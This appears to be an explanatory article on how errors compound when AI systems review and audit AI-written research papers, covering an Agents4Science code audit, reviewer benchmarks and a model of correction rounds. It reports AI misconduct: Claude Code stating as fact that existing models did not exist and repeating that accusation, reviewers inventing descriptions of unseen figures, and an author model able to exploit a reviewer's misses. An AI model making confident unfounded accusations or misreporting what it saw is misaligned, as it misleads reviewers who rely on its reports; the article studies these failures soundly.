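# Error compounding when AI reviewers audit AI-generated research claims

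## What happens when AI systems check research written by AI systems?

Since about 2024, AI systems built on large language models (programs trained on very large amounts of text, which can write prose and code) have produced whole research papers, from the idea through the experiments to the manuscript. Other AI systems read these papers, score them, try to refute them and inspect the code behind them. Sometimes another system reads the reviews and makes the final decision. Errors compound when a mistake made at one step survives into the next, which adds mistakes of its own. A checker can overlook a wrong statement or report an error in a correct one. Researchers have long worried about overlooked errors. Invented errors get less attention, though the public records of a 2025 conference contain one.

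### The audit of submission 284

Researchers at Stanford University and the company Together AI organised Agents4Science, a one-day online conference in October 2025 that required an AI system as the main author of every paper and used AI systems as reviewers. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that the organisers received 315 submissions, rejected 62 as incomplete and had three language models score the remaining 253. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 on a six-point scale went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews, and the programme committee accepted 48. The organisers also ran what they call an "agentic audit", in which an AI agent opens the submitted code and judges whether it could have produced the paper's results. Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* page lists each audit's outcome next to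 the paper's review scores.

Submission 284 came with code that calls OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, audited the submission. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025), dated 14 October 2025, gave it a risk level of "HIGH". Claude Code raised seven red flags and marked two of them critical. One critical flag was that the submission contained no experimental results. The results folder held only a note pointing to an anonymous external site, and no script computed the paper's statistics. Anyone who opens the folder can confirm that this complaint is fair.

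The other critical flag concerned the names of the models. The configuration file asked for "gpt-5", "gpt-4.1", "o3" and "o4-mini", and Claude Code wrote that these names "do not exist in OpenAI's public API as of January 2025". (An API is the interface through which outside programs call a model.)

The models did exist. OpenAI's *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (2025) announced that both models were available to developers through its API on 16 April, and it mentioned GPT-4.1 as another API model. GPT-5 followed on 7 August. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives the API name as "gpt-5", as in the configuration file, and also announces a launch on Microsoft's Azure platform. By the date of the audit, developers had been using o3 for nearly six months and gpt-5 for almost ten weeks. The conference had used GPT-5 as one of its three reviewers, alongside Google's Gemini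 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

The phrase "as of January 2025" probably explains the mistake. In a report from October, it suggests that the model relied on training data with a cutoff date and did not look the names up. Going by OpenAI's release dates, the sentence is literally true of gpt-5, o3 and o4-mini in January, but that is irrelevant to code submitted in September. In the same entry, Claude Code added that o3 and o4-mini "are not actual OpenAI model names", which was false in October on any reading.

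Claude Code then repeated the error throughout the rest of the report. It noted that the file contained no API keys, which it conceded is normal for submitted code, but combined this with the "non-existent" names to suggest that the experiments had run on private infrastructure that nobody could replicate. It cited the names as a reason the code was unlikely to reproduce the paper's results, listed them again under inconsistencies, and advised reviewers to demand that the authors explain whether the names were codenames, private models or typos. A reader tallying the objections would have counted the same mistake several times.

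It is hard to tell how much the false statement affected the overall rating, since the missing results might have earned a "HIGH" without it. A comparison with submission 197 suggests that it may have mattered. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2024) on that submission describes code that also needs Azure access and arrived without result files, yet the risk level is only "MEDIUM". But that code did compute its own metrics, so the two cases differ in more than the model names. The audits are also inconsistent about the facts. Agents4Science's *Audit Summary* for submission 213 mentions the authors' use of "ChatGPT-5" with no suggestion that it might not exist. The year 2024 on the report for submission 197 is a mistake, because the conference did not take submissions until 2025. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2024) on submission 157 has the same error. It is dated 15 October 2024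 but cites data from July and August 2025. In that report, Claude Code also faulted the authors for a 37-day time span that appeared to be off by one day.

The audit cannot have led the conference to reject submission 284, because the organisers released their decisions on 5 October, nine days before the date on the report, according to the timetable in Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025). The audit labels still matter somewhat. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the team behind one accepted paper, lists a code audit among the checks that the paper passed.

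### An accusation is also a claim

A research claim is a single statement in a paper that can be right or wrong, such as a number, a proof step, a citation or a conclusion. A reviewer's statement that a claim is wrong can also be right or wrong, and it needs evidence that bears on the point in dispute.

Claude Code's evidence against submission 284 was the file and line number where "gpt-5" appears. That line shows only that the code requests gpt-5. Claude Code gave no source for the claim that mattered, that the model does not exist. A hurried reader could easily mistake the exact line number for proof of the accusation.

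On the same day, Claude Code audited submission 295, a paper about finding new catalysts, and made a serious, well-founded accusation. The paper reported results from density functional theory (DFT), a standard quantum-mechanical method for predicting the properties of materials. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) on that submission quotes lines, under the comment "Mock DFT results for demonstration", that set a formation energy to −0.5 plus a random number between −0.3 and 0.3. Another function returned a random number between 0 and 0.2 as its measure of stability, while the paper stated that 82% of the candidates met a stability threshold. Anyone with the files can check these lines, which show that this code did not calculate the published values. Claude Code left open where the values came from, naming manual calculation, different code and fabrication as possibilities. It gave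 both this accusation and the baseless one the label "critical".

The organisers' reference checker reported uncertainty better. It searched the web for every work that a submission cited, and when it found no match it flagged the reference as a potential hallucination, meaning a source that a language model may have invented. Bianchi and colleagues estimate that only about 44% of submissions received no flags. The word "potential" matters because a failed search can mean either that the work does not exist or that the search was poor. Claude Code could have correctly written that it was unable to confirm the model names, and a person could then have checked them in a minute. Instead it made an over-claim, a statement stronger than its evidence, as authors and human reviewers also do.

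### Who does what

The *author agent* is the AI system that does the research and writes it up. A *reviewer*, human or AI, reads the paper and reports its strengths and weaknesses, often with a score, and usually without running any code or experiments. A *refuter* receives one claim and an instruction to show that it is wrong. An *auditor* checks a paper, or a review of a paper, against underlying material such as code, data and cited sources. The *meta-reviewer* reads the reviews and makes an overall judgement, as an area chair does at a conference. At Agents4Science, AI systems served as authors, reviewers and auditors, and the human programme committee served as meta-reviewer, but Bianchi and colleagues do not describe a refuter.

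An auditor depends on what the authors hand over. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Submission 284 fits that pattern, with working code but an empty results folder.

A *verification chain* is a series of checks in which later checks act on what earlier ones reported. The later stages often see only the report, not the work being checked. A meta-reviewer who received the audit of submission 284 would have read that gpt-5 does not exist, next to a line number and the word "CRITICAL". The meta-reviewer would have needed to already know that gpt-5 exists, or to look it up, to doubt the claim.

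### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

Suppose a set of papers contains 100 claims, of which 20 are wrong. An auditor catches 12 of the wrong ones and also flags 8 of the 80 sound ones.

| | Auditor flags the claim | Auditor passes the claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 12 errors found | 8 misses | 20 |
| Sound claims | 8 false alarms | 72 rightly passed | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

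A *miss* is a wrong claim that the auditor doesn't flag, and a *false alarm* is a sound claim that it flags as wrong. *Recall* is the share of wrong claims that the auditor flags, here 12 of 20, or 60%. *Precision* is the share of flagged claims that are actually wrong, here also 12 of 20. The two are equal only because the auditor happened to flag as many claims as there were errors. The *base rate* is the share of claims that were wrong before anyone checked, here 20%.

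Deleting every claim the auditor flagged leaves 80 claims, 8 of them wrong. This halves the error rate from 20% to 10%, but it also removes 8 sound claims. If the audit is instead posted online beside the unchanged papers, readers get no warning about 8 of the wrong claims and see 8 sound ones flagged by mistake.

Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the auditor. Write *r* for recall, *b* for the base rate and *f* for the share of sound claims that the auditor wrongly flags (here 8 of 80, or 10%). Then

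precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

With *b* at 20%, this gives the 60% from the table. If the same auditor checks claims by more careful authors, who get only 5% of them wrong, precision drops to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.095), or 24%, so about three out of four accusations are false.

*Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* reports that human experts confirmed 263 of 316 findings sampled from AI audits of 2,500 papers, a precision of 83.2%. That is a strong result for an automated auditor, but precision doesn't measure how many errors the audits missed or how common errors are across the papers.

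Papers also disagree about which outcome to call "positive", so their error rates are easy to misread. When a reviewer is looking for errors, a positive is an error found, and a false positive is a false alarm. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) uses the word the other way round. It presents the AI Scientist, a system that writes machine-learning papers, and an Automated Reviewer that accepts or rejects them. The team tested this reviewer on papers that a major conference had already accepted or rejected. In their results, a dummy reviewer that rejects everything has a false positive rate of zero, so "positive" must mean "accept". A false positive is therefore a paper that the reviewer accepted and the conference had rejected, which would count as a miss when looking for errors.

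On papers from 2025, the Automated Reviewer accepted 52% of those the conference had rejected and rejected 17% of those it had accepted. For human reviewers, the rates are reversed, at 17% and 52%. Yamada and colleagues took the human figures from a 2021 experiment in which two committees judged the same submissions. Both the AI and the humans have a balanced accuracy of 0.66, because that measure averages the success rates on accepted and rejected papers and doesn't show which is lower. Converting the labels matters here because a reader who took "false positive" to mean "false alarm" would think this AI reviewer too strict, when it is lenient. The comparison with humans is rough because the two judged papers from different conferences, as Yamada and colleagues point out, and because a conference decision doesn't establish which claims are true. All results below appear as misses and false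 alarms, whatever labels the original papers used.

### Why people build such chains

The most obvious reason for using AI reviewers is the volume of AI-written papers. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* reports an estimate by Jeff Clune, one of The AI Scientist's developers, that the system produced a passable paper within 15 hours for about $140. In the same article, information scientist Jodi Schneider says a graduate student might take a full semester to write a first accepted workshop paper. Yanan Sui, senior workshop chair of a leading machine-learning conference, expects AI-written papers to make things "much worse" for a review system already under strain. Human referees read no faster than before, so organisers use AI for the first round of review. At Agents4Science, AI reviewers removed 174 of the 253 complete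 submissions before any human expert assessed them.

Developers also build reviewers into the research systems. The first version of one such system, presented in *The AI Scientist* (2024), used an automated reviewer for an initial evaluation of its papers. Yamada and colleagues' later version, which *Nature* published in March 2026 as Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), relies on model judgements at many points. A model that can read images inspects each plot, and if it finds a problem, the system marks the whole experiment as "buggy". Experiments run in four stages, and after each one a language model picks the most promising result as the starting point for the next. The system drops the other branches, so a bad pick shapes everything that follows. Once the manuscript is done, the Automated Reviewer writes five separate reviews, and a model acting as area chair combines them into a single accept-or-reject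 decision.

Yamada and colleagues mainly used these verdicts to measure paper quality. They report that it rises steadily with newer underlying models and with more computing power per paper. The trend across models is statistically very clear. But the same AI reviewer accepts about half of the papers a conference would turn down, so the trend shows that it rates the papers more highly, not that a larger share of their claims is correct. An automated reviewer can also be too strict. In a small independent test of the AI Scientist's reviewer, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) found that it rejected nine of ten human-written papers, four of which human reviewers had accepted.

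For their one trial with real peer review, Yamada and colleagues had people, not the Automated Reviewer, choose three manuscripts to submit to a workshop. The people choosing checked, among other things, that the code did what the paper described. One manuscript scored above the average acceptance threshold for the workshop, which accepts 70% of submissions, and the team then withdrew it as planned.

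An automated reviewer has even more influence when its scores are used as a training signal. In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained one model to write papers and another, CycleReviewer, to review them. In each cycle, the writing model drafted three papers from the same list of references, CycleReviewer scored them, and training pushed the writing model towards the highest-scoring draft and away from the lowest-scoring one. CycleReviewer's average error in predicting the scores that papers received was about 27% smaller than that of individual human reviewers. The writing model's papers reached an average simulated score of 5.36, compared with 5.24 for human preprints and 5.69 for accepted papers.

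To save time, however, Weng and colleagues had the writing model make up its experimental results during training. They disclose this, and their paper opens with a warning that they do not advocate using language models to write papers. Because there were no experiments, no draft could earn a higher score by reporting more accurate results. When the reviewer's score is the reward, a missed error can also do more than let one wrong claim through. The author agent can learn from the miss, and its later papers may contain more errors of the kind that reviewer overlooks.

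## How many real errors do AI reviewers find, and how many do they invent?

An author agent that trains against an AI reviewer can exploit only the errors that the reviewer overlooks. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, May 2025) was an early attempt to count such misses. It introduced SPOT, a set of 83 published papers with 91 known errors, each serious enough to prompt a correction or a retraction. The errors came from authors' withdrawal notes and from PubPeer, a website where readers criticise published papers, and the papers' own authors had confirmed all of them. OpenAI's o3 did best of the ten models tested, but it found only 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its complaints matched a known error. Over eight runs on the same papers, the models rarely found the same error twice. Results also depended heavily on the kind of error. When an error counted as found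 if any of four attempts caught it, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs, but none of the duplicated figures.

Son and colleagues counted a complaint as correct only if it pointed to a listed error, and counted every other complaint as false, even if it was true. A precision of 6.1% therefore means that about 94 of every 100 complaints didn't match the list, and some of those may have been right. In one of their case studies, Gemini 2.5 Pro objected that a materials-science paper gave a surface area in square centimetres per gram where it needed square metres, a factor of 10,000. If the paper does print square centimetres, Gemini was right, but the complaint would still lower its precision unless this error was on the list. Some of the unlisted complaints were certainly wrong, because experts who read the models' output found misunderstandings of the kind a student might have.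 Pooling the two percentages suggests that o3 found about 19 listed errors and made roughly 300 other complaints, between three and four per paper, but nobody knows how many of those 300 identified real errors.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Authors have publicly admitted few errors, and no list of them is complete. Most later studies therefore plant errors in good papers, so the experimenters know what a reviewer should find.

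In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite passages in papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference to invalidate a key claim. The resulting 713 papers each had one planted error. Five models then ranked the passages they thought most likely to contain a major error. GPT-5 included the planted error in its top three passages for 19.2% of papers and in its top ten for 39.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 included it in its top ten for 21.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 19.8%. Xi and colleagues intend these lists to help human reviewers decide where to look, and those reviewers can tolerate some wrong guesses. But the test can't measure how often models raise false alarms, because a model asked for ten passages has to list mostly passages without the planted error.

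Models do better when a paper contains more errors and when they read it more closely. Tu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PaperAudit-Bench*, planted more than ten errors in each of 220 papers that leading conferences had selected for talks. On a subset of 46 papers, GPT-5 found 51.4% of the errors in a single pass and about 62% when it worked through each paper section by section with notes on the whole document. Part of GPT-5's lead over other models came from making more complaints. On average, the models found 62% of the errors that GPT-5 had written but only 43% of those written by xAI's Grok 4. Conclusions that went slightly beyond their evidence were among the hardest errors to catch, and models noticed contradictions and faulty methods more readily.

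A planted error may be easier to spot than a natural one because the text around it still fits the original. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested the same review system on both kinds. For the planted errors, a language model mapped the claims, evidence and methods of 257 conference papers and recorded how many steps separated each item from a main claim. The team then planted 1,164 contradictions at different distances. In their system, Claude Sonnet 4 reads the main text three times, first for an outline, then in detail, and then to write the review. With four reviews per paper, the system caught more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as the next-best system. It caught fewer contradictions further from the main claims, where an error does less damage.

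The same system found far less in papers that their authors had withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv. It identified the stated reason for withdrawal in 16.1% of cases, or 26.1% when similar complaints also counted. The AI Scientist's automated reviewer scored 9.0% and 13.7% on the same papers.

Odd wording in the planted contradictions explains some of this gap. Human readers judged that 34% of a set of 50 did not flow from one sentence to the next. Most of the withdrawn papers also come from theoretical mathematics and physics, while the review systems are built for machine learning. Withdrawal notes can also be too vague to match. One note mentioned only a flaw in Lemma 9. The AI review had questioned the proof's reliance on that lemma and its "intricate algorithm", but the AI judge did not count this as an exact match. The 16.1% is therefore probably too low. Even so, the more lenient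 figure of 26.1% is well under half of what the system achieved on the most central planted errors, so planted-error results may not apply to real papers.

### A request for a review and a request for errors

Conferences usually ask reviewers for an overall assessment, and an AI reviewer given that instruction may never look for mistakes. Xi and colleagues describe an early experiment by Ryan Liu and Nihar Shah in which GPT-4 struggled to find flaws in 13 papers when asked to review them, but did better when told to look for errors.

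In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2026) altered papers so that their results, interpretations and claims were no longer consistent with each other, then checked whether the automatic reviews changed. Across a range of review generators, the faulty logic had no significant effect on the reviews. The measure is indirect because, according to Xi and colleagues, who describe an earlier version of the experiment, it tracks how much attention a review gives to a paper's soundness, not whether the review names the flaw. A review could mention the planted flaw and still score as unchanged if it dropped another complaint about soundness. But if reviews stay much the same when a paper's conclusions stop following from its results, an editor who relies on them gets no warning.

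In an August 2026 audit titled *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 submissions to a machine-learning conference and confirmed that a careful reader could detect each one. Two models that can read images, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review. When also told to check the numbers against the tables and the claims against the figures, they found 22.2%. In the ordinary reviews, neither model noticed when a sentence reversed the direction of a trend. The models also scored generously, with averages between 7.0 and 8.1 out of 10 for every group of papers, including clear rejections that human reviewers had scored 3.4 on average.

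Alharbi also found that half of the reviews written from the text alone described figures the model had not received, although its instructions were to write "not assessable" in that case. Both models are old for 2026, and Pixtral, judging by its version number, dates from November 2024, so these results are weak evidence about current systems.

Review systems can also include specific steps for finding errors. The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's largest, gave an AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with separate stages for a paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The model could run code to test mathematics and search the web for related work, and it criticised its own draft before finalising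 it. The conference produced all the reviews in less than a day, at under a dollar per paper.

To test the system, the team planted 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. A single prompt asking for a review caught 43% of them, and the full system caught 64%. For errors of correctness, the figures were 61% and 76%. For errors about a paper's significance, the stage devoted to significance found 53%, but the full system reached only 45% because some errors it had found were left out of the final review.

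### Better reviews than paid experts write

The strongest evidence for AI reviewers comes from comparing them with unusually good human ones. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, used manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to review drafts before journal submission. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey about their human reviews, 88% rated their quality high or very high. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two reviews of each of 124 manuscripts, one using the instructions given to the human experts and no tools, and the other using a tailored prompt and web search. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the AI reviews with 134 human ones, judging each pair in both orders. A review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

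According to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), GPT-5.5 preferred the web-assisted AI review in 132 of 134 pairs and had no consistent preference in the other two. A chart on King and Worthington's page for the paper shows the AI review ahead in 87% to 100% of pairs, both overall and in each area of reviewing. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that the result held when GPT-5.5 also received the full manuscript.

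An AI judge may prefer AI-written text, so King and Worthington also had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style and, in a separate test, compared only reviews of similar length. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that the AI reviews still rated higher in both tests. Three former journal editors, who did not know that one review in each pair came from an AI, chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. However, they had not read the manuscripts, so they would have had trouble telling when a persuasive complaint was about something the paper never said.

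For that reason, the audit of individual statements matters more here than the contest. EconoTimes reports that 57 of 1,039 assessments (5.5%) of claims in AI reviews written without tools found the claim incorrect, compared with 152 of 956 (15.9%) for human reviews. A claim counted as incorrect if the manuscript contained evidence against it. Claims that nobody could verify stayed in the total but did not count as errors. The audit therefore measures how often a reviewer misreads the paper. It would be less likely to catch a false statement about the outside world, such as Claude Code's claim that gpt-5 did not exist, because a manuscript rarely contains evidence to refute it.

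Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, relays other researchers' objections to the study that nearly all the papers were quantitative, that a language model devised the dimensions of the comparison, and that the editors were probably not experts in the papers' subjects. Erz nonetheless agrees that language models are excellent at reviewing papers. King and Worthington disclose that they helped create and run rapidPeer, a conflict of interest. They did not measure whether authors improved their papers more after reading the AI reviews.

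None of these objections accounts for the margin, and the audit gives a specific reason to trust the AI reviews more than the human ones about what a paper says. But the study can't show how many errors the AI reviews missed, because nobody knew how many errors the 124 manuscripts contained. The AI reviews could have missed most of the errors and still clearly beaten the human experts, since a reviewer that finds 40% of the errors in a paper could easily beat an expert who finds 20%. Xi and colleagues cite controlled studies in which human experts overlooked major errors and still recommended acceptance.

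Survey respondents at AAAI had similar impressions. Biswas and colleagues collected 5,834 responses from authors, reviewers and senior committee members, who rated AI and human reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews scored higher on six of nine criteria, and their biggest advantage, 0.67 points, was in identifying technical errors. They were rated worse for overemphasising minor issues, by 0.38 points, and for making technical errors, by 0.22. Among the reviewers and committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI had raised concerns a human would have struggled to find, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Since respondents chose whether to answer and knew which reviews came from the AI, the ratings may partly reflect their attitudes to AI.

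These results disagree with the low recall figures partly because of the age of the models. SPOT's best model, o3, came out in April 2025. *Beyond Imitation* appeared in October 2026, but its system runs on Claude Sonnet 4, one of the reviewers at Agents4Science a year earlier. *FLAWS* and *PaperAudit-Bench* also tested models from 2025. King and Worthington used a 2026 model, Claude Opus 4.8, but didn't plant any errors. None of these studies measured how many planted errors a 2026 frontier model finds, so it is unclear how much of the gap newer models have closed.

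### When experts check every complaint

The roughly 300 unlisted complaints in SPOT might have been mostly real or mostly invented, and finding out requires someone competent to read complaints like these one by one. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) did so in *To Err Is Human*, the source of the 83.2% precision mentioned earlier. Their checker makes two calls to GPT-5. The first looks for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions between text and tables, and the second rechecks each complaint and removes those it classifies as false. The checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper across 2,500 papers from three machine-learning venues.

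Members of the team confirmed 263 complaints across 60 papers, which is more than four real mistakes per paper in work that had already passed peer review. If the papers in SPOT were similar, a large share of o3's unlisted complaints could have been correct, although o3 had no second call to filter out its mistakes. The team drew the 60 papers from those in which the checker had reported at least one potentially substantive mistake, so precision on an average paper may differ from 83.2%.

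One of the confirmed mistakes was a paper's claim that a dataset contained 30 million pairs. GPT-5 correctly objected that it contained only about 0.3 million. GPT-5 had no search tool, so it must have remembered the figure from its training data. In the audit of submission 284, Claude Code probably relied on memory too, but it was wrong about gpt-5. The two accusations sound equally confident, so a reader can't tell from the wording which one to trust.

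The team also measured recall by planting 90 errors in copies of five papers that its members had co-authored. Over three runs, the checker found an average of 60% of them. It did best on mathematical errors, at 66.7%, and worst on wrong cross-references, at 53.8%. Few other studies report both recall on planted errors and precision checked by people. Together, the two measures suggest that the checker is usually right when it flags an error but misses two errors in five.

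Individual researchers have had similar experiences with newer models. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published mathematics papers. It flagged mistakes in five, and all five were real. One was in a proof in his own 2023 paper, in a section he had long doubted. This result is encouraging but weak evidence, because a checker whose flags are right only 55% of the time would get five out of five about once in twenty tries.

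Precision also depends on how many points a reviewer raises. On PeerReview Bench, a set of 78 papers, CMU reports a precision of 95.5% for its own CMU Paper Reviewer, against 59.8% for Stanford Agentic Reviewer and 57.6% for OpenAIReview. The CMU system averaged 4.7 points per paper, while the other two averaged 11.1 and 18.6. Multiplying precision by the number of points gives about 4.5 good points per paper for the CMU system, 6.6 for Stanford's and 10.7 for OpenAIReview. The longest list might suit an author who has time to check everything, but a meta-reviewer who takes complaints at face value is better off with the shortest.

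### Correct but unimportant

A reviewer's complaint can be true without being important. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, gives a clear example in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). He and four colleagues asked GPT-6.1 Sol to extract the main theorems from mathematics papers on arXiv and search for explicit counterexamples. One valid counterexample shows that a theorem is false as written. After a verification step, the team sorted the results by severity. A "major" error means that a central claim needs reworking, a "minor" error has a simple repair, and an "edge" case has a gap in the literal statement even though the author's intention is clear.

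| Worst finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major | 5.9% | 1.5% |

An error in the edge category might be a paper's claim that every tree (a connected network without loops) has at least two leaves, or end points. A tree with a single point has none, so the claim is false, but every mathematician would understand that the author meant trees with at least two points. Adding four or five words fixes the claim, and nothing that depends on the theorem changes.

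GPT-6.1 Sol found a counterexample in 64% of the earlier papers. If every valid counterexample counts as a real error, then 64% of these papers contain a false theorem. The share falls to 36% without the edge cases and to 6% if only major errors count. The definition of a real error also affects the reviewer's apparent precision. Of the earlier papers in which GPT-6.1 Sol found a counterexample, 43% had nothing worse than an edge case and only about 9% had a major error. An auditor that reported all of them as "critical" would greatly overstate the problems in most of the papers, even though every counterexample was valid.

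Language models sometimes include this limit in their output. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), a study of language models on randomly chosen mathematical conjectures, some AI-written counterexamples came with a paragraph headed "Scope". These paragraphs limited the refutation to the conjecture "exactly as stated" and often listed changes to the wording that would rescue the conjecture. A meta-reviewer who reads such a paragraph can see at once that the problem is small. If an intermediate summary shortens it to "conjecture refuted", the summary overstates the finding, even though nobody has made a mathematical mistake.

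Severity is hard to judge even when the AI and human reviewers agree that there is a mistake. *To Err Is Human* reports 263 confirmed mistakes. GPT-5 had marked 76 of them as potentially substantive and the human checkers marked 86, but they agreed on only 62. GPT-5 therefore rated 24 mistakes as less serious than the checkers did and 14 as more serious. The AAAI respondents, by contrast, complained of too much emphasis on minor issues.

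The fall in major errors, from 39 of 656 papers to 2 of 137, has at least two possible explanations. Gehrunger thinks some authors probably now run an AI check before posting and fix what it finds. He adds that recent papers are partly AI-generated, and a model may have more trouble finding errors in an AI-generated argument. The counterexample search can't show whether the papers have improved or their errors have become harder to find, because it counts only the errors GPT-6.1 Sol found.

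### What nobody has counted

None of these studies established which of a paper's claims are sound, so we can't calculate what share of sound claims a reviewer wrongly flags. Several do allow a rougher measure, the average number of wrong statements per review.

| Reviewer | What counts as wrong | Wrong statements per paper |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 checker, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues | Human checkers rejected the complaint | 0.9 |
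| Claude Opus 4.8, King and Worthington | The manuscript contradicts the statement | just under 0.5 |
| Paid human experts, King and Worthington | The manuscript contradicts the statement | 1.1 |
| CMU Paper Reviewer, CMU | The point lowers precision on PeerReview Bench | 0.2 |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer, CMU | The same | 4.5 |
| OpenAIReview, CMU | The same | 7.9 |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because they use different definitions and different papers. They do suggest that a careful AI reviewer makes about one false statement per paper or fewer, while one that writes many comments can make several. In King and Worthington's study, the human experts made more than twice as many false statements as the AI, so a fair assessment of AI false alarms has to include a comparison with human reviewers.

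The studies of planted errors provide almost no evidence on how many errors AI reviewers invent. Tu and colleagues state that a complaint matching no planted error is not necessarily false, since even excellent papers have other faults. Biswas and colleagues report recall for their planted errors but not precision. Teo and colleagues used unaltered papers to test whether the AI judge would wrongly credit a review with finding an error that had never been planted. It almost never did, which makes their recall figures more trustworthy but doesn't show how many of the reviews' other complaints were wrong. In their feedback on the system, authors disagreed most with the weaknesses it had listed, which could be because those weaknesses were false alarms or because the authors were defending their work.

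This gap matters more as papers improve. Suppose a checker finds 60% of major errors and wrongly reports a major error in 1% of sound papers. If 6% of papers have a major error, as in Gehrunger's earlier group, the formula from the previous section gives a precision of 79%. If only 1.5% do, precision drops to 48%. If the checker wrongly reports a major error in 3% of sound papers, precision is 56% and 23% respectively. Nobody has measured the rate of false reports this finely, yet a difference of two percentage points can determine whether a reported major error is probably real. None of these studies compared false reports on AI-written and human-written papers either.

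## How do misses and false alarms add up along a chain?

A false alarm harms a paper only if someone acts on it. If an author agent rewrites every claim that an auditor flags, some correct claims will become wrong. The paper then improves only if the rewrites remove more errors than they introduce, and a simple mathematical model can show when another check is worthwhile.

### One round of corrections

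Let *e* be the share of a paper's claims that are wrong. An auditor catches a share *d* of these errors, and the author agent repairs a caught error with probability *r*. The auditor also flags a share *f* of the sound claims, and "correcting" one of those makes it wrong with probability *h*. (The precision formula earlier used *r* for recall and *b* for the base rate. From here on they are *d* and *e*.) After one round the share of wrong claims is

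*e*′ = *e* − *e*·*d*·*r* + (1 − *e*)·*f*·*h*.

The round helps only if it removes more errors than it creates, that is, if *e*·*d*·*r* is greater than (1 − *e*)·*f*·*h*.

In the earlier example, 20 of 100 claims are wrong, and the auditor catches 12 of the errors and flags 8 sound claims. If the author agent repairs three out of four caught errors (*r* = 0.75) and spoils every sound claim it is told to correct (*h* = 1), it repairs 9 errors and creates 8. After it has dealt with all 20 flags, the paper has 19 errors instead of 20.

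These inputs are illustrative. A recall of 60% matches the GPT-5 checker in *To Err Is Human*, but the other values are guesses, and *h* = 1 is the worst case. The model also treats every claim as either right or wrong and assumes that changing one claim doesn't affect the others, which is rarely true of a proof.

### Where repeated rounds end up

If the rates stay the same, further rounds take the 19 errors to 18.6, then 18.3, and the share settles at

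*e*\* = *f*·*h* / (*d*·*r* + *f*·*h*),

which is 0.1 / 0.55, or about 18%. It never reaches zero unless *f*·*h* is zero. The same number is also the break-even point. A paper with more than 18% wrong claims improves and a paper with fewer gets worse, so a careful author who starts with 10 errors in 100 claims would have 14.5 after one round with this auditor.

The formula has some experimental support. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived an equivalent formula for models that answer a question again after seeing their previous answer. They measured how often a model kept a right answer and how often it fixed a wrong one in a single round, then used these rates to predict its accuracy over five rounds. The predictions fitted the measured accuracy well across eight models and eight datasets. When the team varied the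 starting accuracy, the final accuracy was the same, as the formula implies.

Two 2026 papers reach the same break-even condition for systems that check and repair their own work. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies a repairer that rewrites every answer, right or wrong, so only *r* and *h* matter. With the measured values, another round of repair helps if more than about 5% of answers are wrong in a favourable setting, but only if more than 71% are wrong in a deliberately difficult one. The same fixed number of rounds can therefore help one system and harm another. Five forced rounds raised the share of valid answers from 74.0% to 87.5% in the favourable setting and cut it from 70.0% to 11.6% in a difficult one.

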